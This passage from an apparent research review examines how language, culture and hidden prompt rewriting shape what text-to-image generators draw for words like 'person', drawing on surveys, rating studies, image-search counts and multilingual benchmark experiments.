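Two years later, the group compared countries in *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024). They surveyed 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States, 1,068 to 1,170 in each country. They used similar stories about advertising and hiring, but replaced assertiveness and likability with age and beauty.

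People in all four countries tended to reject judgements of intelligence and trustworthiness but accept judgements that someone wears glasses or has a certain expression. The countries differed most clearly on beauty and skin colour, and opinions on both also varied widely within each country. Many participants called beauty subjective. Many thought software could easily detect skin colour, but some of them considered it irrelevant to the decision or feared discrimination.

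Participants in Kenya were the most favourable overall and those in Japan the most critical. Ullstein and colleagues classified participants' reasons as positive, negative or neutral.

| Country | Positive reasons | Negative reasons | Neutral reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 53.1% | 42.9% | 4.0% |
| United States | 42.1% | 51.1% | 6.7% |
| Argentina | 38.0% | 55.3% | 6.7% |
| Japan | 30.8% | 58.4% | 10.8% |

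Some of the differences between countries may have little to do with faces. Each sample roughly matched its country's mix of ages, so 52 percent of the Kenyan participants were under 35, compared with 21 percent of the Japanese. People in some countries may also be more likely to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which would be method bias.

The survey also had a translation problem. In English, the question was whether a judgement was "justifiable", and the Japanese version used a close equivalent. The Spanish version used "razonable" (reasonable), which the researchers thought was more suitable. They noted that different adjectives had not affected the answers in the 2022 survey, but that survey compared only English adjectives, so it can't show that a Spanish word and an English one work in the same way. Part of any difference between Argentina and the other countries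 could come from the wording.

Some answers bear on the word "man", such as one participant's objection that "appearance does not imply a person's gender". Someone who believes this has little reason to deny that any adult in a picture is a man, although they may still picture a typical man when they hear the word. The reasons people gave about gender varied within and between countries. If this view is more common in one language community than in another, the two might accept different ranges of pictures for "man".

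### Ratings of generated pictures in ten countries

For the CulturalFrames benchmark, Nayak and colleagues asked people about pictures. The benchmark covers Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. They used a language model to write short English prompts about family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates, drawing on the Cultural Atlas, an educational website about customs in different countries. Three people from the relevant country checked each prompt, and Nayak and colleagues kept the 983 that at least two approved.

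Four image generators each produced one picture per prompt, except for 295 pictures that safety filters blocked, mostly Imagen 3 pictures of children. Three people from the relevant country rated each of the remaining 3,637 pictures, giving 10,911 ratings. Most of the raters were born and raised in that country and still lived there.

The raters scored how well a picture fitted its prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. If they gave less than 1, they said whether the picture failed an explicit expectation, which the prompt mentions, or an implicit one, which people from the culture would take for granted. GPT-Image had the highest average score (0.85), followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.66) and Flux (0.63).

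#### How the failure rates fit together

Nayak and colleagues report that the generators missed cultural expectations 44 percent of the time, explicit expectations 68 percent and implicit ones 49 percent. These are percentages of different things. The 44 percent is the share of all ratings that were below 1, including half marks. The other two are shares of those imperfect ratings, and they overlap because a picture can fail in both ways.

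| What the rater found wrong | Share of imperfect ratings | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Only something explicit | 50.3% | 22% |
| Only something implicit | 31.2% | 14% |
| Both | 17.9% | 8% |

Adding the last row to each of the others gives 68 percent for explicit failures and 49 percent for implicit ones. Raters reported an explicit failure in about 30 percent of all ratings and an implicit one in 22 percent.

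The 22 percent is the most relevant figure here, because many explicit failures have nothing to do with culture. One German rater marked down a picture meant to show friends hugging in a café because nobody in it was hugging. The same rater also objected that people don't typically drink beer in a café, an expectation the prompt didn't state.

#### Differences between the countries

About two thirds of the comments from raters in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil were complaints about explicit failures. In Japan and Iran only about a third were, and most comments concerned missing rituals, clothes or local settings. Nayak and colleagues conclude that generators more often fail to meet implicit expectations in Asia and the Middle East.

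That may be right, but the Japanese and Canadian raters each saw only pictures for their own country's prompts. The generators may have depicted Japan less well, the Japanese prompts may have left more details unstated, or the Japanese raters may have been stricter. The Japanese raters were also the oldest group, averaging 44, and older raters in the study tended to give lower scores.

Several comments are about people's appearance. A Brazilian rater thought the people in a picture of families sharing fish on Good Friday looked Asian, not Brazilian. An Indian rater thought the children in a picture of a Sikh classroom looked foreign. These raters expected people in pictures of their own country to look a certain way. But the prompts specified Brazil and India, so the expectation could have come from the name of the country rather than the word "families" or "children". To connect it with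 word meaning, researchers would have to show that Brazilians also expect Brazilian-looking people when a Portuguese prompt doesn't mention Brazil.

#### Expected pictures and stereotypes

Raters flagged 10 to 16 percent of each generator's pictures as stereotyped. These flags correlated only weakly with the overall score raters gave a picture (−0.21), while fit with the prompt correlated more strongly (0.68). A rater could therefore object to a stereotype and still rate the picture fairly well. The difference between the pictures people expect and the pictures they want thus seems to matter in practice, and a single overall score would hide it.

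The raters also saw only one picture per prompt from each generator, so they could not judge whether a generator's pictures were suitably varied. Someone might accept a picture of an elderly man for "a person" but object to ten pictures that all showed elderly men. When Nayak and colleagues had Flux draw four pictures for each prompt, the average number of distinct pictures was only 1.5, according to a measure of variety.

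#### Agreement among raters and with automatic metrics

People from the same country often disagreed about the same picture. Nayak and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the amount that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.32 for fit with the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. An alpha of 0.32 means that raters disagreed about two thirds as much as they would have if they had rated at random. Alpha for fit with the prompt ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 within individual countries.

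Some raters noticed the same fault but judged it differently. Two Chinese raters agreed that a picture did not show the porridge eaten at the Laba Festival, but one gave it 0 and the other 0.5. Others noticed different faults. Of the two Brazilians who commented on the Good Friday picture, one complained about the people and the other about the fish, which looked raw.

Automatic metrics agreed with the raters even less than the raters agreed with one another. Human ratings of fit correlated with one another at 0.38. The best metric, UnifiedReward, reached 0.31, and VIEScore, which uses a large AI model to judge the picture, reached 0.30. By the attenuation formula, a perfect metric could reach about 0.62 even against a single rating, so both metrics have more room to improve than the comparison with human raters suggests.

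CLIPScore, which compares CLIP's embeddings of a picture and its prompt, performed consistently poorly. This result casts doubt on the CoCo-CroLa score that compares pictures with the English word, but not necessarily on cross-consistency.

### The same pictures in three regions

To compare communities directly, researchers need people from each to rate the same pictures. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison, with more than 65,000 annotations from raters in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The pictures showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were real photographs from the three regions, and the rest came from two image generators.

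For some of the pictures, raters said which regions had objects or backgrounds like the ones shown. Raters were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs from their own region as typical. Outsiders were often more willing than locals to accept generated pictures with stereotyped features, such as simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia or rural scenes for Africa. In a follow-up survey, a rater in Southeast Asia said they looked for "classy or elegant" places when deciding whether a background was European.

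Benchmarks that reward cultural adaptation have to get their expected pictures for Japanese prompts from Japanese speakers, not from other people's ideas of Japan. If a generator put a kimono in every picture made from a Japanese prompt, a foreigner might think it well adapted, but a Japanese speaker might find it ridiculous.

Raters in different regions sometimes disagreed about whether the object was in the picture. Some Southeast Asian raters did not accept certain generated pictures of storefronts in Southeast Asia as storefronts, though raters elsewhere did. The same happened with pictures of cooking pots in Africa. Both are everyday nouns like those in CoCo-CroLa, and the examples suggest that the range of pictures people accept for such a noun can vary by region even if the word has a clear translation. But Hall and colleagues describe the variation in recognising objects as slight.

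Their results on similarity are more encouraging for CoCo-CroLa. In another task, raters saw a reference picture and chose which of two others showed a more similar object. When one picture's embedding was clearly closer to the reference's, raters nearly always chose that picture. Embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 matched human choices better than those from an older model, and where the raters lived made little difference.

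People in different regions thus seem to agree reasonably well on which objects look alike. If they also agree about pictures of people, the main weakness of the cross-consistency score is its use of English pictures as the standard, not how it measures similarity. Raters agreed less about which picture was more appealing, which is closer to what people want.

### Disagreement inside a community

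If an African rater and a European rater disagree about a cooking pot, the cause may be regional or merely individual, since two African raters might have disagreed just as much. Hall and colleagues had only one rater per region for each picture, so they can't tell which explanation is right for any single picture. Averaging over thousands of pictures helps, but each region had only 15 to 25 raters, so a few people with unusual habits could affect a whole region's results.

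A study can separate the two kinds of disagreement if all communities rate the same items, with several raters from each community for every item. The table compares the studies on these two points.

| Study | What people judged | Groups compared | Same items for every group | Several people per group for each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelmann and colleagues | Software that interprets faces | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
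| Ullstein and colleagues | Software that interprets faces | Four countries | Yes, in translation | Yes |
| Nayak and colleagues | Fit of a picture with its prompt | Ten countries | No | Yes |
| Hall and colleagues | Region, similarity and appeal | Three regions | Yes | No |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Harmfulness of a picture | Ethnicity, age and gender | Yes | Yes, for the broader groups |

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful measurements. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 generated pictures with their prompts. The raters came from 30 groups, each defined by one of five ethnicities, one of three age ranges and one of two genders, such as white men aged 28 to 43. Between 20 and 30 people rated how harmful each picture was to themselves and to others. Agreement was low, with an overall reliability of 0.24.

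They then calculated a group association index for each group:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that members of a group agree with one another no more than with outsiders. The index was 1.12 for Black raters, 1.06 for white raters, 1.04 for South Asian raters, 0.99 for Latino raters and 0.98 for East Asian raters. It was higher for some narrower groups, reaching 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, although only about two people from that group rated each picture. After a correction for the number of tests, only the results for Black raters overall and for Black raters in the two younger age ranges were statistically significant.

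Even at the higher index values, raters within each group disagree a great deal. If Black raters agreed with everyone else at a level of 0.24, they would agree with one another at about 0.27 with an index of 1.12, and at only 0.33 with an index of 1.39. Knowing someone's group therefore helps little in predicting how that person will rate a particular picture.

Small differences between groups can still change whether a panel judges a particular picture safe. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for pictures that one group would probably call unsafe and everyone else safe. Among the 450 pictures chosen for possible bias, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each called 24 to 28 pictures unsafe that the other raters called safe, or about 6 percent. An average over all the pictures would hardly show these disagreements.

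These figures can't be applied directly to language communities, because the groups differ in ethnicity, age and gender, not language, and the raters judged harm, not what they expected a picture to show. Rastogi and colleagues also favoured pictures on which trained raters had disagreed, so overall agreement would probably be higher on a random selection.

CulturalFrames also found variation within countries. Chilean raters aged 18 to 24 gave pictures an average of 0.77 for fit, while those aged 45 and over gave 0.45. That gap of 0.32 is larger than the 0.22 between the best and worst generators. In China, men gave an average of 0.70 and women 0.60. The Chilean gap probably depends on very few older people, since the country had only 35 raters, with an average age of 31. Even so, it is a reason not to treat three raters as representative of a country.

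The four-country survey meets both conditions, but Ullstein and colleagues did not calculate how much of the variation came from differences between countries. A rough calculation illustrates how large that share could be. In the hiring story, beauty ratings had a standard deviation of 2.0, which gives a variance of 4. Suppose that two countries averaged one point above the overall mean and the other two one point below it, a large difference on a seven-point scale. The variance between countries would be 1, and three quarters of the variation would still be among people in the same country.

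A community's expectations can be meaningful even when its members disagree. The 80 percent in the worked example could mean that every English speaker expects a mixture, or that 80 percent of speakers expect only the first kind, and the score would be the same. But wide disagreement among speakers of each language makes a difference between languages harder to detect.

### The missing question about the bare words

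None of these five studies asked speakers of several languages what they expect to see for the words "face", "person" or "man" on their own. The two surveys about software showed no pictures. Hall and colleagues used objects and a dog. DIVE used prompts people designed to produce harmful pictures. Every prompt in CulturalFrames describes a scene from a particular culture.

To estimate the proportions in the formula for the benchmark's loss, researchers would have to ask people which kind of picture they expect, not only whether a picture fits the word. The question would have to use the ordinary word in each language.

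Such surveys would also need many more participants than the rating studies had for each picture. Suppose each person makes one choice, and 80 percent of English speakers and 70 percent of Japanese speakers expect a particular kind of picture. By the usual standards, a survey would need about 290 people in each language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the Japanese figure were 50 percent, about 40 people in each language would be enough.

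## Image search and commercial generators in everyday use

People type words like "person" into search engines every day, although the surveys did not ask what people picture for that word. Google Images returns many pictures for a single word, and they vary with the searcher's language and country. Commercial image generators also produce pictures from single-word prompts, although some rewrite the prompt first.

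### Searches for "person" in 58 countries

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) counted the men and women in Google's image results for "person". They searched in each country's main language through a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. They chose "person" because even languages with grammatical gender can have a single word for both men and women, such as Spanish "persona".

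A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis sorted the first 100 results by whether they showed a man or a woman. Vlasceanu and Amodio then compared the share showing men with the Global Gender Gap Index, which rates countries on the gaps between men and women in work, education, health and political power.

In August 2021 the VPN worked for 37 countries, and men's share was higher in countries with more gender inequality (β = 0.47). This means that men's share was 0.47 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of inequality. Three months later, a different assistant repeated the search in 52 countries and found nearly the same relation (β = 0.50). Together the two rounds covered 58 countries. With a single predictor, β equals the correlation, so inequality accounted for 22 percent of the variation between countries in the first round and 25 percent in the second.

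Men made up about 30 percent of the Belgian results, half of the Finnish and Icelandic ones, and 90 percent of the Hungarian and Turkish ones. Grammar does not seem to explain this range. Results were similar for languages with and without gendered nouns, and Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish all lack grammatical gender. The relation with inequality also held after adjusting for the percentage of women in each country's population.

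A single search gives only a rough figure for a country. Among the 30 countries in both rounds, men's share of the results in August correlated at 0.60 with their share in November. If the changes between rounds were random error, the highest correlation any measure could have with these results would be √0.60, or about 0.77, under the attenuation formula. The observed correlation of 0.50 would then imply a correlation of about 0.65 with a country's typical results.

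### How search results changed prototypes

Vlasceanu and Amodio also tested whether such results affect what people picture. They asked 130 Americans about four unfamiliar occupations, including peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Participants first guessed whether someone in each occupation was more likely to be a man or a woman, and most guessed a man. They then saw an invented page of Google results for the occupation, which showed 90 percent men for some occupations, as in Hungary and Turkey, and equal numbers of men and women for others, as in Finland and Iceland.

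When participants answered again, they chose a woman 58 percent of the time after seeing equal numbers of men and women, and 31 percent of the time after seeing mostly men. The mostly male pages barely changed their original guesses.

Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant for a job in each occupation. They chose the woman about 24 percentage points more often when they had seen equal numbers of men and women. In a statistical analysis, the change in prototype accounted for about two thirds of this effect. This estimate may be too high, because participants had just said who was more likely to do the job and may have wanted to be consistent.

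Two more experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, compared pages showing 90 percent men with pages showing 70 percent women, as in Belgium. Participants' prototypes shifted towards whichever sex they had mostly seen. The last experiment also repeated the hiring task, and participants' choices shifted the same way.

These experiments support the earlier suggestion that people come to expect what they usually see. They also show that prototypes can differ even when the meaning is the same, since "peruker" had the same definition for everyone. But Vlasceanu and Amodio chose unfamiliar occupations because participants would have few associations with them. People have seen other people all their lives, so one page of search results would probably change their idea of a typical person much less.

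### From search results to expectations

The searches come closer to directly testing Saxon and Wang's claim about "person" than any of the surveys or drawings. They use the word alone in many languages, count something visible, and provide the kind of proportions that the loss formula needs. But search results can differ from what speakers expect for several reasons.

Google can only return photographs that someone has published near the search word. If a country's websites mostly use the word for "person" in reports about crime or politics, the results may contain many men even if speakers don't picture a man when they hear it. Gender inequality could have the same effect by keeping women out of the jobs that photographers cover.

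Vlasceanu and Amodio translated their search words with Google Translate and checked each one by translating it back into English. In Hungarian, "személy" and "ember" can both mean "person", but "ember" can also mean a man. Turkish also has two words for "person", "kişi" and "insan". Both words in each pair could pass this check but bring up different photographs.

The searches also changed language and location together, so they can't show how much either contributed. The results also depend on how Google ranks pictures. Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) show in *Representativeness and face-ism* how much results can differ between search engines. In March 2021 they ran automated searches for the English word "person" from London, Ohio and California on four search engines. Google returned about as many women as men, Bing and Yandex mostly men, and Baidu mostly women.

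The language and locations were the same for all four search engines, so the differences came from the engines and the pictures they had indexed. When Ulloa and colleagues added the word "intelligent", men's share of Google's results rose to about 70 percent. They suspect that Google had corrected its results for the plain word without removing the underlying bias. If Google made such corrections more thoroughly for English than for Hungarian or Turkish, part of the difference between countries would come from Google's priorities.

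### What two generators draw for "a person"

Image generators also differ in how they depict the same English word. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each model generated 400 pictures for each of four prompts, or 3,200 in all. Every prompt contained the word "photorealistic". Face analysis software then classified the person in each picture as a man or a woman.

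| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The software classified about 96 percent of the people from each generator as white. It also estimated that the people in GPT Image 1.5's images were about five years older on average (31.7 versus 26.5).

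The generators' faces also differed in skin tone. Balestrio corrected the pictures for lighting and assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick types, which dermatologists use to classify skin from palest (I) to darkest (VI). For "a person", 94 percent of GPT Image 1.5's faces were in the two palest types, compared with 28 percent of Gemini's. Make-up may explain part of the gap, because Gemini drew mostly women and blush makes skin measure darker. Almost no faces from either generator were in the two darkest types for this prompt.

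For "a person", one company's generator produces a woman by default, while the other's usually produces a man. This difference more plausibly comes from the companies' different training pictures and later adjustments than from what the word means. Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its data, but did not test this.

Near-synonyms can also produce very different results. With GPT Image 1.5, men's share was 36 points lower for "someone" than for "a person", although Wierzbicka and Goddard treat "person" as another way to express the basic meaning SOMEONE. If a benchmark used "a human being" as the source prompt and treated "someone" as its translation, the difference in the mix of men and women alone would lower the score by 0.21 (0.3 × 0.984 × 0.717, using the similarities from the worked example), even though both prompts are in English. A translator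 who has to choose between two Hungarian words for "person" could cause a similar drop without making a mistake.

#### The loss with real proportions

The search results and the generators' defaults can replace some of the invented numbers in the loss formula. Suppose Google's results match what people in Turkey, Finland and Belgium expect for "person". The table shows what each generator's loss would be from giving people that mix instead of copying its own English pictures of "a person". The similarities are 0.8 and 0.5 as before, and a negative loss is a gain.

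| Expected mix | Loss for GPT Image 1.5 | Loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey (90% men) | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| Finland (50% men) | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Belgium (30% men) | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Gemini's score would fall by 0.26 if it met Turkish expectations, while GPT Image 1.5's would rise slightly. The expectations are the same for both generators, so the difference comes entirely from their English pictures. For "person", the size of the distortion can therefore depend more on the generator tested than on how much two language communities disagree.

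### Hidden rewriting of prompts

Researchers who benchmark an image generator assume that it responds to the prompt they wrote. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines three commercial systems in which a language model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the generator. Users typically can't switch this step off, and the companies' websites don't show them the rewritten prompt, though programmers could retrieve it from these three systems.

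Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages, from 280 English descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room". They translated each description for 31 combinations of a language and a country or region and added the place, as in "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations.

The rewritten prompts added many details missing from the originals. For "a couple", Imagen 4's rewrite described a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. For "a family", DALL-E 3's described an East Asian mother, a white father and three children of other ethnic origins having a picnic. Neither original mentioned a place. When a prompt did name one, the additions were often clichés, such as snow-dusted buildings behind a lawyer in Finland, or the Sydney Opera House and a koala with an Australian politician.

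#### Which places changed the text most

Urman and colleagues measured how far each rewritten prompt was from the rewritten English prompt that named no place. They used one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, so 0 means no difference. Prompts about the United States were closest, averaging 0.21 to 0.31 across the three systems, followed by British prompts. Finnish prompts about Finland were among the furthest, at up to 0.47. An American setting thus seems close to the rewriting models' default.

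A large distance is not necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland may well look different from one in Texas. Urman and colleagues therefore checked whether the rewriting models added the same few words whatever the topic. They found the ten most distinctive words each system added for each place, then measured the share of prompts that contained at least one of them. For Swiss and Nordic places, that share was 77 to 96 percent. Words like "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared even in prompts about politics or advertising. The most distinctive words for Egypt included "pyramid" and "sphinx", and those for Mexico included "sombrero" and "mariachi".

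#### A test of cause

An image generator might add a kangaroo to any picture of Australia, so clichés in rewritten prompts don't prove that the rewriting causes clichés in the pictures. To test whether it does, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two generators that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They used English prompts about the United States, Britain, Australia and India, which GPT Image 1.5's system had rewritten. Another model then described the pictures.

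Rewriting the prompts made the pictures more stereotyped. With Flux, the word "union", mostly from "Union Jack", appeared in 12 percent of the descriptions of pictures made from the original British prompts and 40 percent of those made from the rewritten ones. The word "desert" appeared in none of the Australian descriptions before rewriting and in 14 percent after. India was a partial exception, because both generators drew traditional clothes and ornaments even from the original prompts.

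The same generator made both versions, so this is good evidence that rewriting prompts can change the pictures. A smaller experiment with prompts about Switzerland found that rewriting changed the pictures beyond the effect of translating the prompt into German, French or Italian. However, Urman and colleagues chose one small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to rewrite all the prompts in these tests, and a larger model might add fewer clichés.

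The prompts also named a place. A rewriting model that adds snow to "a lawyer in Finland" may do so because of the word "Finland", and might not add it to a Finnish prompt that just says "a lawyer". Researchers need tests that vary only the language to separate its effect from that of the place name.

### What a benchmark measures after rewriting

DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever the original language. GPT Image 1.5's system returned 52.6 percent of its rewritten prompts in other languages. About a sixth of the WORLDVIEW prompts were originally in English, so roughly 60 percent of the non-English prompts stayed in a language other than English. The share ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the language, country and topic.

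If a system translates every prompt into English, a test in Japanese mostly measures the language model's translation. The image generator receives an English description and may be unable to process Japanese at all. This may not matter to someone who only wants good pictures, but the score doesn't measure what the image generator associates with the Japanese word, or whether those associations match those of Japanese speakers.

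The language model also selects one of the word's possible meanings. Translating Spanish "maestro" or "maestra" as just "teacher" loses the sex that the Spanish word specifies, and translating both "baba" and "fuqin" as "father" would hide the difference between the two Chinese words.

Translation of this kind could hide the ceiling. If the language model turned the words for "person" in all seven languages into the same English prompt, the cross-consistency scores would be about as high as when English is compared with itself. This would be true even if Japanese and Hebrew speakers expected very different pictures.

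Rewriting can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to language. Microsoft, which offers DALL-E 3 to its customers, warns that rewriting is partly random, so one prompt can lead to many different pictures. A benchmark that requests ten pictures for each word may therefore be scoring pictures made from ten different prompts. If the added details make the pictures more varied, the cross-consistency score falls. A low score for "person" might then mean only that the language model added different clothes, ages and backgrounds each time.

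Saxon and Wang's own results might include this kind of effect. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 that made its pictures more diverse when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender. If the change applied to the version Saxon and Wang tested, it would have affected words like "person" more than words like "airplane".

Safety filters can also remove more pictures in one language than in another. DALL-E 3 refused 72 percent of WORLDVIEW's political prompts about China in simplified Chinese, but fewer than 17 percent of those about English-speaking countries. Averages over the remaining pictures would therefore come from different sets of prompts.

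### The leading generators in late 2026

OpenAI's generators lead two public rankings. On Arena (2026), where people vote between pictures without knowing which generator made them, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was first for art on 29 November with 1,422 points, four more than GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst is also first on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, followed by GPT Image 2.5 Flare, GPT Image 2 and Grok Imagine Image 2.0. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in its *AI大模型周榜* (2026) that the best-placed Chinese generator on Arena was ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, in 11th place. The site cautions that Arena's rankings reflect users' preferences and don't measure ability directly.

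Whether OpenAI's system rewrites a prompt depends on how programmers send it. According to OpenAI's guide *Image generation*, they can send a prompt directly to GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst or to a general model such as GPT-6 Astra, which then calls the image generator. OpenAI says that the general model "will automatically revise your prompt" and that programmers can read the revised text. The same image generator could therefore get different scores on a benchmark, depending on which method the researchers used.

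Other companies give users less control. Microsoft's customers can't switch off or customise prompt rewriting for DALL-E 3, although they can read the rewritten prompt. xAI, the company behind Grok, also rewrites prompts, but its system stopped returning the new text around March 2026, just before Urman and colleagues planned to test it. Without that text, researchers who found an unexpected picture for "person" in Japanese could not tell whether it came from the language model's rewriting or from the image generator.

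## Controlled tests of image generators in several languages

Commercial systems often rewrite a prompt before the image generator receives it, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of language mostly test generators they can run themselves. They send the same request in many languages and keep everything else fixed, including the random noise the generator starts from. Any difference between the pictures must then come from the wording. These tests leave little doubt that language changes pictures of people. But a generator that works poorly in a language also produces different pictures in it, so the differences are hard to attribute to word meaning.

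### Nationalities requested in 14 languages

Holtermann and colleagues built their test around three words, "person", "man" and "woman". They combined each with 171 cultural identities, mostly nationalities, in three short templates such as "a photo of a German person". This produced 1,539 English prompts. Native speakers translated them into 13 other languages, including Chinese, Finnish and Amharic (a language of Ethiopia), and took care to keep the three words distinct. Seven image generators each generated one picture per prompt in each language, about 150,000 pictures in all.

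Each prompt contains two cues to culture. A Finnish request for a photo of a German person names a German but is written in Finnish. A generator that understands the request should draw a German, and the Finnish wording should hardly matter. Holtermann and colleagues measure which cue a picture follows more closely:

score = cos(identity average, picture) − cos(language average, picture)

The identity average is the mean embedding of all pictures requested for one identity, across all languages. The language average is the mean embedding of all pictures from prompts in one language, across all identities. Suppose a picture of a German, requested in Finnish, has a similarity of 0.62 with the identity average for Germans and 0.70 with the language average for Finnish. Its score is 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08, so it is closer to the language average. With similarities of 0.70 and 0.65, the score would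 be 0.05, and the picture would be closer to the identity average.

The generators' mean scores ranged from −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL to 0.05 for AltDiffusion, the only generator with a positive mean. Kandinsky 3's mean was −0.007. The scores are small partly because most pictures of people resemble both averages to some extent.

Holtermann and colleagues called the effect of language strong when a generator's median score for a language fell in the lowest quarter of all such medians. By this definition, every generator except AltDiffusion showed a strong effect in at least two languages, and some did in as many as six. But because the cutoff is relative, about 25 of the 98 combinations of seven generators and 14 languages would count as strong however small the effects were.

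To check the score, three people, from China, Germany and India, chose the best-fitting culture for each of 450 pictures. Their five options were the identity in the prompt, a culture that matched the prompt's language, and three random others. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.551 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more when they chose one of the two relevant cultures than when they chose a random one. The score matched the majority's choice for 74.0 percent of the pictures, but for only 51 percent of those from English prompts. Holtermann and colleagues think this is because English prompts produce more varied pictures, so their average is a poor guide to any single one. Comparisons that involve English are therefore the least reliable.

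### Forests, blood and butterflies

An image model then described each picture in words, and Holtermann and colleagues looked for terms that were unusually common for one language. The table gives some of the clearest results.

| Language of the prompt | Generator | Terms in the descriptions | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | Stable Diffusion | Trees | More than 68% |
| Amharic | Stable Diffusion 3 | Terms such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush" | More than 20% |
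| Chinese | Kandinsky 2.1 | Blood | More than 24% |
| Hindi | AltDiffusion | "Indian" | More than 19% |
| Six languages, including Japanese and Arabic | Kandinsky 3 | Terms such as "butterflies" or "dreamlike" | More than 30% |

The trees often stood in snowy forests. The blood and butterflies suggest a simpler explanation than culture for the Finnish and Amharic results, even though Finland has forests and parts of Ethiopia are dry, because there is no reason to think Chinese speakers expect blood in a photograph of a person. The prompts also named nationalities from all over the world, so many of the snowy forests came from requests for someone from a much warmer country. Some pictures contained no people, and Holtermann and colleagues warned the three people who checked the score that they might see landscapes or animals.

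The generators' training also supports this. Only three of the seven officially support languages other than English, and none of those three supports Finnish, Hindi, Amharic or Turkish. AltDiffusion, which was not trained on those four languages, followed the named identity in most languages but leaned towards the language of the prompt in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish. FLUX.1 had strongly negative scores in Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese. *IMAGINE-E* (2025), a broad comparison of generators, had already found that FLUX.1 did poorly with Chinese and Japanese prompts, and suggests that the cause may be a text encoder that supports only English.

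Holtermann and colleagues also studied how two of the generators process prompts. A text encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the researchers generated images from the output of intermediate layers as well as from the final output. The language of the prompt usually made little difference in the early layers. Its influence grew in the later layers, which normally extract more of the meaning. In Kandinsky 3, the scores for European languages moved back towards zero from layer 20 onwards, while those for most of the Asian languages became more negative. Holtermann and colleagues infer that an encoder trained on too little text in a language relies on the language's surface form. Such a generator may detect that a prompt is in Finnish but not that it describes a person, and then produce the kind of image that usually accompanies Finnish text.

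They also compared the descriptions with a published list of national stereotypes. FLUX.1's pictures from Chinese prompts matched 61.9 percent of the Chinese stereotypes, while its pictures from Finnish prompts matched none of the Finnish ones. This gap reflects the lists more than the pictures, because the Chinese list has 22 entries, including "red", "bright" and "tea", and the Finnish list has only "sauna".

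#### People compared with houses

Holtermann and colleagues repeated the test in seven languages with prompts about houses, such as "a photo of a house a German person lives in". The scores for houses correlated at 0.876 with those for people. Where the language of the prompt strongly influenced pictures of people, it generally had a strong influence on pictures of houses too. This suggests that words like "person" do not cause special trouble across cultures.

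This counts against an explanation based on the meaning of "person", though less than the high correlation suggests. The house prompts also contained the word "person" and the name of a nationality, so the two sets of prompts shared much of their wording. A correlation also shows only that the scores rise and fall together, so the effect could still have been larger for people than for houses in every language.

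Comparing "person", "man" and "woman" is more useful to Saxon and Wang, because all three words were tested in the same languages and on the same generators. In Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, pictures for "woman" depended on the prompt language more than pictures for "man" or "person" did. In Russian, Turkish and Finnish, they depended on it less. Generally poor handling of a language can't fully explain this, because it should affect all three words about equally. Differences in the words' meanings may contribute, but the training pictures are at least as plausible a cause. For example, Japanese captions containing the word for "woman" may often accompany pictures of kimonos.

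### Grammar and the sex of the person pictured

Grammar can also change a picture even when languages agree on what a concept means. Saxon and Wang thought that grammatical features such as gender had limited influence on image generators, which don't depend on correct grammar. Later tests on words for people suggest that the influence can be large.

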